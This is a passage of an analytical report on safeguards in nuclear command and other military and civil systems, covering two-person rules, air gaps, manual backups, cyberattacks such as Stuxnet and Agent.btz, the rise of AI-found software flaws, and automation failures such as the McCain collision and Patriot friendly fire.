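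Both sides could be right about the zeros. According to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available, so the zeros may have been only the normal position of the dials, with the real code stored in the equipment. But the evidence favours Blair on the more important question of whether crews needed anything from outside to unlock their missiles. Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 describes a plan to take the code out of the control centres to end their "independent launch capability".

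Strategic Air Command added the electronic lock to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. It wanted fewer crews to save money, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let officers nap on duty. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that commanders had ignored it. If so, the lock was probably a considerable improvement on the two-person rule as crews actually practised it.

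Even the more relaxed rule proved hard to enforce. In April and May 2013, officers at the Minot and Malmstrom missile bases napped with the blast door open, according to an Associated Press report in the NZ Herald. One Minot officer admitted he or she had done it a few times before. At Malmstrom, a maintenance worker noticed the violation. The crew's deputy commander first denied it, then confessed and said her commander had encouraged her to lie. In this case, the second person helped conceal the violation instead of reporting it.

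Time also reported that, according to Air Force officials, similar violations had often gone undetected. The Air Force said other safeguards had kept the missiles secure, which is plausible because an intruder would have had to pass guards and a locked elevator before reaching the door. But crews who know about those safeguards may see less reason to close the door, which is the overcompensation Sagan warned about.

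Colleagues can also fail together without being dishonest. In July 2008, three Minot officers fell asleep in a rest area while in possession of launch-code devices, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. All three were fatigued, so having more people did not help.

Other failures cast doubt on whether officers were competent to check each other. After a March 2013 inspection gave Minot's crews the equivalent of a "D", the Air Force suspended 17 officers from launch duty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cold Comfort* (2013). In January 2014 it took 34 officers off duty because of widespread cheating on a proficiency test, which investigators had discovered while looking into illegal drug use, according to KCRW's *Cheating Scandal Rocks Air Force Nuclear Missile Crews*. The Air Force acknowledged a "lack of integrity" in a statement but said its leaders remained confident in the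 nuclear force.

The Air Force relies on tests to establish that each officer could recognise the other's mistake. Once cheating is common, the scores are no longer evidence of this, although officers who cheat may still know the material and have only wanted a higher mark. Two officers who cheat together have also shown that they will not report each other.

Even trained people in a team can miss a colleague's error. In May 2014 the chief of a three-man maintenance team did $1.8 million of damage to a Minuteman missile by taking a step that was not in the instructions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He was properly trained, and his two colleagues did not prevent the mistake.

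The most serious of these failures occurred in August 2007, when airmen at Minot loaded a B-52 with 12 cruise missiles that were due for retirement, without noticing that six still carried nuclear warheads. The team that took the missiles out of storage, the people who moved them, and the airman who inspected the aircraft before take-off all skipped or cut short their checks. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana. Nobody realised the warheads were missing until about 36 hours after the missiles left storage.

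Several people at each stage could have caught the error, and no lone saboteur was involved. The checks were supposed to back each other up, but each group apparently trusted that the previous one had sent the right missiles. The records and markings were also poor. A simple electronic tracking system that sounded an alarm when a warhead left storage might have helped more than requiring two more signatures.

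### The false missile alert in Hawaii

Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018, a civilian accident, shows what can happen without two-person control. One warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency could send an alert to every phone, television and radio station in the state without asking anyone else.

Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, told the Federal Communications Commission that a supervisor started an unannounced drill at 8:05 a.m. on 13 January by playing a recording over the phone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but wrongly included the words "this is not a drill" in between. The incoming supervisor had misunderstood the plan and was not there to oversee the drill.

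Three officers heard the recording on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later said he had missed the word "exercise" and thought the attack was real. He selected the live alert from a menu that also contained the test messages. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for a test, and he clicked "yes". The alert went out at 8:07, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same systems.

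Officials had at first blamed a wrong choice on the menu, according to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* (2018). The commission's staff could not interview the officer, so they were not certain which explanation was right. A second person would probably have helped in either case, because the other officers in the room understood that it was a drill.

The agency now requires two certified officers to validate every alert and test. MPR News (2018) reported that it also required advance notice of drills to supervisors, prepared a message for correcting false alerts, asked for clearer software and suspended its missile drills. Because of these other changes, the absence of another such false alert would not show how much the second officer contributed.

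The case is still good evidence for requiring a second person when that person has a real chance of noticing the mistake. But if the recording had left out "exercise" altogether, all three officers might have believed it, and two of them could have approved the alert in good faith. A second approval also takes time, and in a real attack a delayed warning could lead to deaths. Clearer software would have reduced the risk of a false alert with less delay.

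### The President and false information

American two-person control governs how people carry out a nuclear order, but not the President's decision to give it. Jacobson (2018) noted in *Q&A* that no Cabinet member can curb that authority. Officers confirm that an order is genuine, and advisers may argue against it, but the President needs nobody else's consent.

Training aims to make missile crews respond automatically to an authentic launch message. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* repeats an old saying among crews that if the site cook brings a launch message with lunch and it proves to be authentic, they act on it. This approach is sensible for the "always" half of the requirement, because two junior officers underground have no good way to judge whether an attack is under way. But it also means that they cannot be expected to catch a President's mistake.

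If a false alarm convinces the President to order a launch, the order is still genuine, so two crews can follow the two-person rule perfectly and start a nuclear war by mistake. The people who might prevent such a mistake are earlier in the chain and judge the warning itself, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

The case for requiring a second official to consent to the President's launch decision is much stronger for a first strike than for a response to an apparent attack. Blair estimated that a President facing a large Russian attack would have at most 10 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles, according to The Japan Times (2017). Finding and briefing another official would use up some of that time, and both would probably rely on the same warning data. Before a first strike, there is usually time to consult because no missiles are on the way, and the main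 danger is one person's bad judgement, which is the kind of error a second person is best placed to stop.

### What the absence of unauthorised launches proves

The public record shows no unauthorized launch of a nuclear weapon. This is some evidence that such a launch is difficult, because thousands of officers have served on missile crews over six decades. If an unstable or angry officer could easily have launched a missile, someone would probably have tried.

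No Minuteman missile was launched without authorisation between 1962 and 1977, when crews apparently had everything they needed to unlock their missiles, and none has been since. This record does not show which safeguard was responsible. The lock may have greatly reduced the risk, but the number of launches is zero in both periods. Even at a constant risk of 18% a year, there would have been a one in twenty chance of no launch in those first 15 years.

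No one knows how often the two-person rule has been tested. It may have deterred officers who considered an unauthorized launch but knew a colleague would stop it, which would have left no trace. It is also possible that no officer ever seriously considered one, in which case the rule has yet to face the threat it was designed for.

Violations offer more evidence than launches because they are more common. Blair cites a list, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Many were mechanical faults, but some were deliberate breaches of the safety rules. Such a list may omit many incidents, since the Malmstrom nap was discovered only because a maintenance worker happened to walk in, and the cheating only because of a drug investigation.

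In addition to relying on its record, the U.S. Air Force studies weapons already in service for ways that someone might launch them without authority, according to its *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019). These studies are probably the best evidence of how well two-person control and the locks work together, but publishing the details could help someone defeat these safeguards.

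## Air gaps and manual backups under cyberattack

Two-person control protects against people who already have access to a weapon. Armed forces use air gaps to keep everyone else out. But an isolated system still needs data, repairs and spare parts, and an attacker may be able to reach it through whatever people bring in.

### What still crosses an air gap

The most familiar route across an air gap is removable media, because somebody has to carry new data and software to the isolated computer, usually on a disc or a USB drive. Technicians also plug in laptops and test equipment that they may have connected to other networks. A supplier can deliver a part that someone has already altered, and an insider can carry almost anything in or out. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) points out that radio and radar receivers are also possible ways into a weapon, and that a weapon with no network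 connection of its own may depend on an electrical system that has one.

Simpler machines don't necessarily close these routes. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence used bugs in 16 IBM typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad to collect every keystroke. The Americans learned of the bugs only through a tip from another country's intelligence service, according to *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

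The panel ranked attackers in six tiers. Those in the bottom two mostly exploit known weaknesses, and those in the middle two can discover new ones. Those in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in well-protected equipment, for instance by tampering with its supply chain. An air gap should stop most attackers in the lower tiers. It makes attacks slower and riskier for those in the top two, but they include Russia and China, the countries most likely to attack American nuclear command.

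### The 2008 infection of classified networks

In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency found a malicious program called Agent.btz on two classified networks, one of which carried top-secret intelligence. According to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), someone in Afghanistan had most likely used a thumb drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified computer. Each infected computer then copied the program onto any drive plugged into it. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that introduced the program.

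William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, called the 2008 cyberattack the most significant breach ever of US military computers, Daniel (2010) reported in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*. Until then, Lynn said in remarks reprinted in CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD*, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

That belief probably did more damage than the program, because an organisation that trusts its outer barrier has less reason to keep track of what is behind it. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the military took nearly 14 months to remove the program, though a security company had rated the family it came from as a very low risk. Gen. Kevin Chilton, who headed Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer for more than a month.

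Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some officers who worked on the clean-up doubted this. If they were right, the case is stronger evidence against relying on air gaps, because the program reached the classified networks without anyone aiming it at them.

Agent.btz got past the air gap, but the isolation may well have stopped it from stealing documents. The program needed instructions from an outside computer before it could steal them, and officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that it ever made contact. This protection is much less useful against saboteurs than against spies, because saboteurs can write all the instructions into the program beforehand.

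In November 2008 the Defense Department banned thumb drives worldwide. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports, and the department later lifted part of the ban. People will keep carrying files across an air gap if they need them on the other side, so a network that delivers only short launch orders should be easier to isolate than one that commanders rely on for fresh intelligence.

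### Stuxnet at Natanz

The Stuxnet program sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Contractors and employees carried it across the air gap on USB drives, according to course notes on industrial security from LMU (2026). It also spread through project files that engineers shared. It acted only when it found the particular equipment used in enrichment, and it needed no outside instructions to do its damage.

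Analysts estimated the damage from inspectors' counts. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them by February 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* noted that this was more than a tenth of the peak number. The counts can't show what broke the machines, but Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges" (quoted in Institute for Science and International Security, 2010).

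In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), the German control-systems specialist Langner listed air gaps, along with antivirus software and security patches, among the responses that showed "a failure to understand how the attack actually worked". He is right that isolation could not have stopped this attack, but it made the attackers' job much harder, since they had to learn the plant's equipment in detail and write a program that could work unsupervised. Far more people could have attacked a plant that was online.

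Manual controls would not have helped much at Natanz either. Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges, so they had no reason to take over. In the fault-diagnosis experiments, people coped much better when an aid became unavailable than when it gave a wrong answer. A gauge connected to the machinery without a computer in between would have been more useful than manual controls, provided operators checked it.

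### Tests of American weapons

The Defense Science Board concluded in 2013 that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent. In exercises, small teams of friendly hackers using tools from the internet usually caused so much disruption that the organisers had to restart without the cyberattack.

Officials regularly checked the reliability of nuclear forces but had not tested most nuclear systems from end to end against the most capable attackers. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the problem for land-based missiles. The lack of an IP address, cited as the reason SACCS was safe, was therefore one safeguard in a larger system that nobody had fully tested.

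Five years later, GAO reviewed cybersecurity tests of weapons under development. Between 2012 and 2017, testers found flaws in nearly every major weapon they examined that could keep it from carrying out its mission. Two testers took an hour to get into one system and a day to gain full control of it. Several programme officials had thought their weapons were safer than other systems and noted that the weapons typically had no direct internet connection.

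Isolation protected one of the weapons satisfactorily against remote intruders, but not against insiders or people who had physical access without permission, such as a visitor touring a ship.

Operators often failed to notice attacks, so they might not have known to switch to a manual backup. One team of testers went undetected for several weeks. Another team forced a system to restart, and the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway. Another system's intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but people ignored it because the alarm was always red.

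These results are only limited evidence about old, isolated equipment. Contractors may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. The tests generally did not target industrial controls or devices that can't connect to the internet, and most lasted only days or weeks. GAO also cautioned that untested systems are not necessarily more or less secure than tested ones.

The Defense Science Board nevertheless recommended more isolation for a small part of the force. It suggested, for example, setting aside 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds and giving them no other missions, because protecting every system against the best attackers would be unaffordable. It also wanted the Pentagon to isolate old systems that nobody could update promptly. Isolating a few systems is more realistic than isolating all of them, since guards can inspect everything that reaches 20 aircraft more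 easily than everything that reaches hundreds.

### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had been inside the companies' networks for months. That afternoon they took over the operators' controls and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, wiped computers, and flooded a call centre with bogus calls so that customers could not report the outages.

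The companies had no air gap, because employees could reach the control systems remotely. But they had breakers that worked by hand and crews who knew how to use them. The crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers, and restored power within about six hours. The control centres were still not fully working more than two months later.

A more automated grid would probably have recovered more slowly from the same damage. Remote control normally lets an operator restore power in minutes, but the attackers had used it to cut the power and then disabled it. A company without manual controls, or with too few people to send out, would have had to repair its equipment first. The attack worried engineers in the United States because many American utilities depended more heavily on automation.

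The comparison does not entirely favour manual operation. A modern company with better security might have kept the attackers out, for example by requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins. The attack also affected only a small part of the country. If it had opened breakers everywhere, the crews would have had many more substations to visit.

Attackers can also plan for a manual recovery. In December 2016, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour before engineers again restored it by hand. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents. If they had succeeded, the engineers might have damaged the equipment by reconnecting it.

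Recovering in six hours is a good result for a power company, and missile crews could often take that long to inspect a silo or lock a missile by hand. But during an attack, they would have to replace a failed warning system within minutes.

### Engineering out the worst consequences

The hand-operated breakers impressed two US senators, Angus King and James Risch, who introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016. Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories and volunteer energy companies would look for new kinds of weakness in control systems and study how to isolate the most critical systems, including by using analogue devices and physical controls. It authorised $10 million for the pilot, a small sum for an industry of that size.

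The Act did not require any company to install such a device. Its main public results have been guidance documents, including a classification of weaknesses in industrial control systems and a national engineering strategy that the Energy Department published in 2022. These documents may lead to better designs, but they don't measure whether analogue barriers have prevented attacks or reduced harm.

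Idaho National Laboratory, whose researchers had wrecked a large diesel generator in 2007 using only digital commands, had already developed a method for deciding where such barriers should go. The method, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, assumes that a skilled attacker will eventually get in.

Engineers first choose the few events that the organisation could not survive. They then map every system, supplier and person involved in the relevant processes and work out what an attacker would need to cause each event. Finally, they change the design so that the attacker can't cause the event even with full control of the computers. For example, they might add a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure and has no software to attack.

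This is a more selective form of de-automation than keeping a whole system old. It keeps computers where a failure would be tolerable and removes their ability to cause the worst outcomes. Danzig's proposal to strip out unneeded functions is similar, but the Idaho method gives engineers a way to decide which functions are worth removing. The laboratory tried it with Florida Power & Light, a large utility. Companies have good reason to keep their worst weaknesses secret, so outsiders know that firms have used the method but not how much it has reduced their risk.

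Nuclear command is harder to protect in this way than a power plant. A pressure valve can be designed to open whenever there is doubt, because losing some production is better than an explosion. The method works better for events that are always bad, such as a warhead arming itself in storage, than for a launch, which under the always/never requirement must always happen when properly ordered and never otherwise.

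### Diverse backups in nuclear reactors

Civil nuclear regulators have dealt with a related problem for decades. A reactor's protection system usually has several identical channels so that it can still shut the reactor down if one fails. But if the channels run the same software, a single programming error can disable all of them.

In 1993 the NRC, the American regulator, adopted a policy that any company proposing a digital safety system must analyse what would happen if such a common-cause failure occurred during an accident. If the failure could disable a safety function, the company needs a different means of protecting the reactor that the same failure is unlikely to affect. This can perform the same function or another one. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers.

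The backup can be another digital system rather than an old or analogue one, although two programs written to the same mistaken specification may fail together. It can also be an operator, but only if the company shows that the operator would have enough time to act. A military could apply the same test to its manual fallbacks, and many would pass for maintenance and storage but few for missile warning.

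The requirement was meant to make new technology safer, but it may also have helped to keep ageing analogue equipment in service despite shortages of parts. The industry complained for years that uncertainty over how to satisfy the requirement discouraged plants from replacing this equipment. In 2023 the NRC began to allow companies to use risk calculations to justify other measures in some cases.

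The reactor policy requires a company to name the failure that a backup is for and show that the backup would survive it. Most military de-automation has no such requirement, and an old computer that just happens to still be in use has not been tested this way.

### AI-found flaws and hurried patches

By 2026, AI was helping both defenders and attackers find software flaws much faster. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in the military networks of the United States and rival states. The government also told leading AI companies that it would review new models to make sure they could not break into the communications networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempted open models, whose code users can customise.

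AI that finds software flaws quickly makes isolation more valuable. If attackers can find a dozen new flaws in a week, a system they cannot reach has an advantage over one whose owners must fix all twelve in time. But such AI also weakens the protection of obscurity. Few programmers understand the assembly language of an old military computer, but an AI model could search a stolen copy of the program for flaws without a specialist. An old system that has had no security updates for years could then be easy to attack for anyone who gets a USB drive or an altered part past the air gap.

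GAO observed in 2018 that when software makers announce a security patch, they also show attackers where the flaw was. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Google warned in November 2026 that hackers were using AI to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fixed. Weapon owners are badly placed to install patches before attackers exploit those flaws. Officials on one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing one could take months.

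An outage at the NSA shows what can go wrong when an organisation patches quickly. On 17 November 2026, the agency's classified internal network, NSANet, began to fail. The agency blamed "scheduled routine maintenance", according to *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that organisations were patching PHP, a programming language widely used for websites, after an alert the month before, and that some systems had not come back up as expected.

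The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). The agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening and staggered their arrival the next day, because logging in put the heaviest load on the network. Sources said that intelligence work and support for the President's trip to Asia continued. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported a day into the outage that AI had helped find the PHP flaws behind the October alert, but that it was still unknown whether AI had found the particular flaw the NSA was fixing.

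NSANet is a closed network for classified information, but it runs some of the same software as other networks. The outage shows that isolation doesn't free an organisation from the pressure to update. After 2008, the NSA also had good reason not to assume that malware would stay out.

Other updates caused failures in the same month. Microsoft traced a worldwide failure of its email and office services partly to a hidden defect in a network fix. It had begun installing the fix in the summer, which shows that a gradual rollout can miss a defect. Apple blamed an internal update for its own outage. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Sen. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought that AI was creating pressure to patch many systems at once, including some "that weren't built to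 handle that pace of change".

Isolation can relieve this pressure by giving engineers time to test patches. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of disabling a system for a day, and three months of testing would cut this to 0.5%. If attackers have a 10% chance each month of exploiting the flaw on a connected system, waiting three months exposes it to a 27% chance of a break-in, so its owners should patch at once. If an air gap cuts the monthly chance to 0.5%, the three-month chance is about 1.5%, and waiting is better unless a break-in would do more than three times as much harm as the outage.

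An intruder in a launch network could block a valid order or forge a false one. When attackers find flaws faster, the monthly chance of a break-in rises, and engineers can safely spend less time testing patches. Each patch also has to cross the air gap, usually on the same kind of removable drive that brought in Agent.btz and Stuxnet. A military that isolates a system and also keeps it current needs a trusted way to carry updates in, an identical system to test them on, and a backup that does not receive the same patch at the same time.

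## Accidents and false alarms that investigators examined

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had put the steering in a more manual mode than the one designated as normal in the Navy's instructions, and investigators concluded that this mode contributed to the collision. People still often cite the accident as proof that manual controls are safer than automated ones, because the ship had new touchscreen controls and the Navy later decided to bring back physical throttles.

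### The *John S. McCain* collision

The ship's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System put the steering, engine controls, radar and charts on computer screens. The Navy bought it partly to reduce crew sizes, since as few as three sailors on the bridge could use it to navigate a destroyer, Miller, Rose and colleagues reported in a 2019 investigation for ProPublica. The *McCain* received the system in 2016 and soon had trouble with it. In August 2017, the system issued 63 alerts. Most were about the steering, and most were quickly fixed.

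The captain, Cmdr. Alfredo Sanchez, often ran the steering in backup manual mode, which turned off some of the automated functions. According to Miller and colleagues, he had lost faith in the system and ordered the switch to manual that morning just after another false alarm. He gave safety investigators a different reason, saying that the mode provided a more direct link to the steering and that "We were more comfortable in that configuration". The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) adds that crews on similar ships also commonly used the mode.

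In the normal, computer-assisted mode, two sailors had to press buttons before steering passed from one station to another. Backup manual mode let a sailor at any station take the steering alone. The designers had good reason to allow this, because sailors elsewhere would have to take over without waiting for approval if an attack destroyed the bridge. The tradeoff was a small version of the always/never problem. The captain had chosen the setting that made steering most available in battle, which meant giving up a form of two-person control that the software enforced.

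At 5:19 a.m. Sanchez noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor, at a neighbouring station called the lee helm, to take over the throttles. During the handover someone also transferred the steering to the lee helm, but investigators never established who. The helmsman turned his wheel, saw no response and called out that he had lost steering. The steering still worked, but from the lee helm. Each man's screen showed which station was in control, but in a small box with text only slightly larger than ordinary type.

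The handover also unlinked the two throttles, one for each propeller. When the lee helmsman obeyed an order to slow down, he slowed only the left-hand propeller, and the ship swung left towards the tanker. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, nobody noticed the mismatch for more than a minute, although displays of propeller speed were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge.

An override button at the helm would have restored steering control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, concluded that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision, according to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. The helmsman thought the button would send control to a station at the stern. Soule notes that the officer in charge of the watch skipped the override because she believed the steering was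 already in backup manual mode, and the button's name suggested that it only switched the steering to manual. Backup manual mode therefore allowed the original mistake and also made the remedy seem unnecessary. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight of the ship. The chief petty officer who trained the crew on the system had received at most an hour of instruction. The lee helmsman had come from a cruiser with a different console, and the 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24. The Board listed the use of backup manual mode as a contributing cause and recommended that destroyers with this equipment use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. It also found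 that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely.

The two-button safeguard would probably have stopped the mistaken transfer, but the helmsman was expecting to hand over the throttles, so he might have accepted a request for the steering without reading it closely.

The collision is good evidence against operators improvising de-automation because they distrust a machine. Sanchez had reason to distrust this system, but neither he nor the Navy had worked out what the more manual mode took away. The accident is much weaker evidence about a bridge designed for manual control from the start, because backup manual mode still ran through the same software and screens. A traditional bridge does not guarantee safety either. Two months earlier, the destroyer *Fitzgerald*, which did not have the new system, had collided with a cargo ship off Japan, and seven sailors died.

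### Back to physical throttles

After the two collisions, Navy engineers surveyed destroyer crews about possible changes to their equipment. The crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Adm. Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's shipbuilding, said throttles were probably the most common request. He called the touchscreen helm "overly complex" and an example of doing something merely because it was possible.

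Galinis also explained that the Navy had no particular specification for bridge design, so shipbuilders had a lot of say in it and chose touchscreens because they wanted to use new technology. Removing the destroyers' physical throttles involved little more deliberation than keeping old computers in nuclear command, where they stayed mostly because nobody replaced them.

Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* reported that the new levers would complement the touchscreens rather than replace them. Anyone on the bridge can see at a glance whether two levers are level, and a mechanical lock can hold them together. The NTSB had criticised the touchscreens because they did not let the lee helmsman feel a mismatch between the throttles, as physical levers would have.

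Replacing a touchscreen with a physical lever does not necessarily reduce automation, because a lever can send its commands through a computer and a touchscreen can control an engine with hardly any automation. On the *McCain*, levers would have helped with the mismatched throttles, but preventing a sailor from taking the steering by mistake required the automated safeguard that the captain had switched off. The Navy could therefore install levers and still accept the Board's advice on computer-assisted steering.

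The Navy was slow to install the physical throttles. It planned the first installation for the summer of 2020, and Miller and colleagues reported that refitting 32 destroyers would take seven years. The *Fitzgerald*'s crew trained on the new throttles in May 2023 for an installation due the following year, according to *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023). The Navy had not turned against digital control, since by 2025 it was also putting new standard control software on its destroyers, according to *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025).

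Sailors at these training sessions praised the equipment, but the Navy's accounts of them contain no figures on accidents or errors. The fleet survey also measured what sailors preferred, and people can prefer a control that does not make them safer, as Sanchez did. Even if collisions fell, it would be hard to credit the levers, because the Navy made several other changes after 2017. For example, Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* describes new watch schedules that protect sleep, and captains must now certify that their crews can transfer control between stations.

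The Navy's simulator in Philadelphia, a replica of a destroyer's bridge where instructors can simulate faults, could provide better evidence. Instructors could unlink the throttles without warning and compare how long crews take to notice with and without levers.

### Friendly fire from Patriot batteries

The Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, is a better test of automation that makes decisions about force. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley, an Army psychologist, led a study of the human causes. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, so the two friendly aircraft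 made up 18% of their targets.

Patriot has two main modes of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies threats but cannot fire until a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely.

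Requiring a person's approval did not prevent every error. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in their CSET report that some of the mistaken engagements took place in semi-automatic mode, with an operator confirming them. They are presumably referring to the Tornado, since Hawley describes the units that shot down the F/A-18 as being in automatic mode. In the Tornado case, the operator accepted the software's classification.

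After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a manual step to give people a second look at each target. Units kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at once. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F/A-18.

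The extra step failed because the step after it was automatic, so the officer in practice made the decision while thinking he was only preparing to make it. In semi-automatic mode, firing would have required a separate decision, though the Tornado case suggests that the crew might have approved the shot anyway.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and warned that operators would have very little time to make decisions about ballistic missiles. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Lack of time is only part of the explanation, because a crew has longer to look at an aircraft than at a ballistic missile. Once the software had classified the aircraft as a missile, the crew believed they had only as much time as a missile would allow.

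Other equipment failed too. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other radars and headquarters, and could be "very much alone". A crew working entirely by hand would have had the same poor information. The Board recommended less automation and more operator control, but also better data links.

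The Board pointed to an extreme imbalance between friendly flights and enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. At a hypothetical error rate of one friendly flight in 10,000 mistaken for a missile, the software would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its targets would be friendly. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one target in 200 would have been friendly. Automatic fire that makes sense against a massive attack can therefore be reckless when attacks are rare, even if the software is equally accurate in both cases.

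Automation also had benefits. The Board judged that eight of the nine missile engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of those missiles did damage. One missile landing on a crowded base might have killed many more than three people. Hawley himself supports automatic operation against a large salvo, which would overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

He mainly criticised the Army's training and culture. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but operators' training did not cover this. They practised set routines in a culture that emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing which said that officers had concentrated on ballistic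 missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss twenty years earlier, and Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992.

The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more friendly aircraft were shot down, but no more enemy missiles came either, so the rule was never tested against a missile attack, the danger it had increased.

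The Army later added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But in 2017 he wrote that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Giving crews more manual control would have required expertise that the Army was still failing to develop.

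### The Navy's Aegis and the *Vincennes*

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system for warships. Both track aircraft and missiles with radar, and both have settings that range from manual identification to firing without human input. But the Army and Navy trained their crews to use them very differently.

Army guidance treated automatic engagement as the starting point. The Navy had several qualified officers and sailors identify each radar track, which they could do by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction and made the crew responsible for the result. Organisations with similar machines can therefore rely on them to very different degrees, and a government could reduce that reliance without removing any software.

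Reducing reliance on automation did not make Aegis safe. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and shown it climbing, according to the analysis cited in the CSET report, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had intelligence warning of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before.

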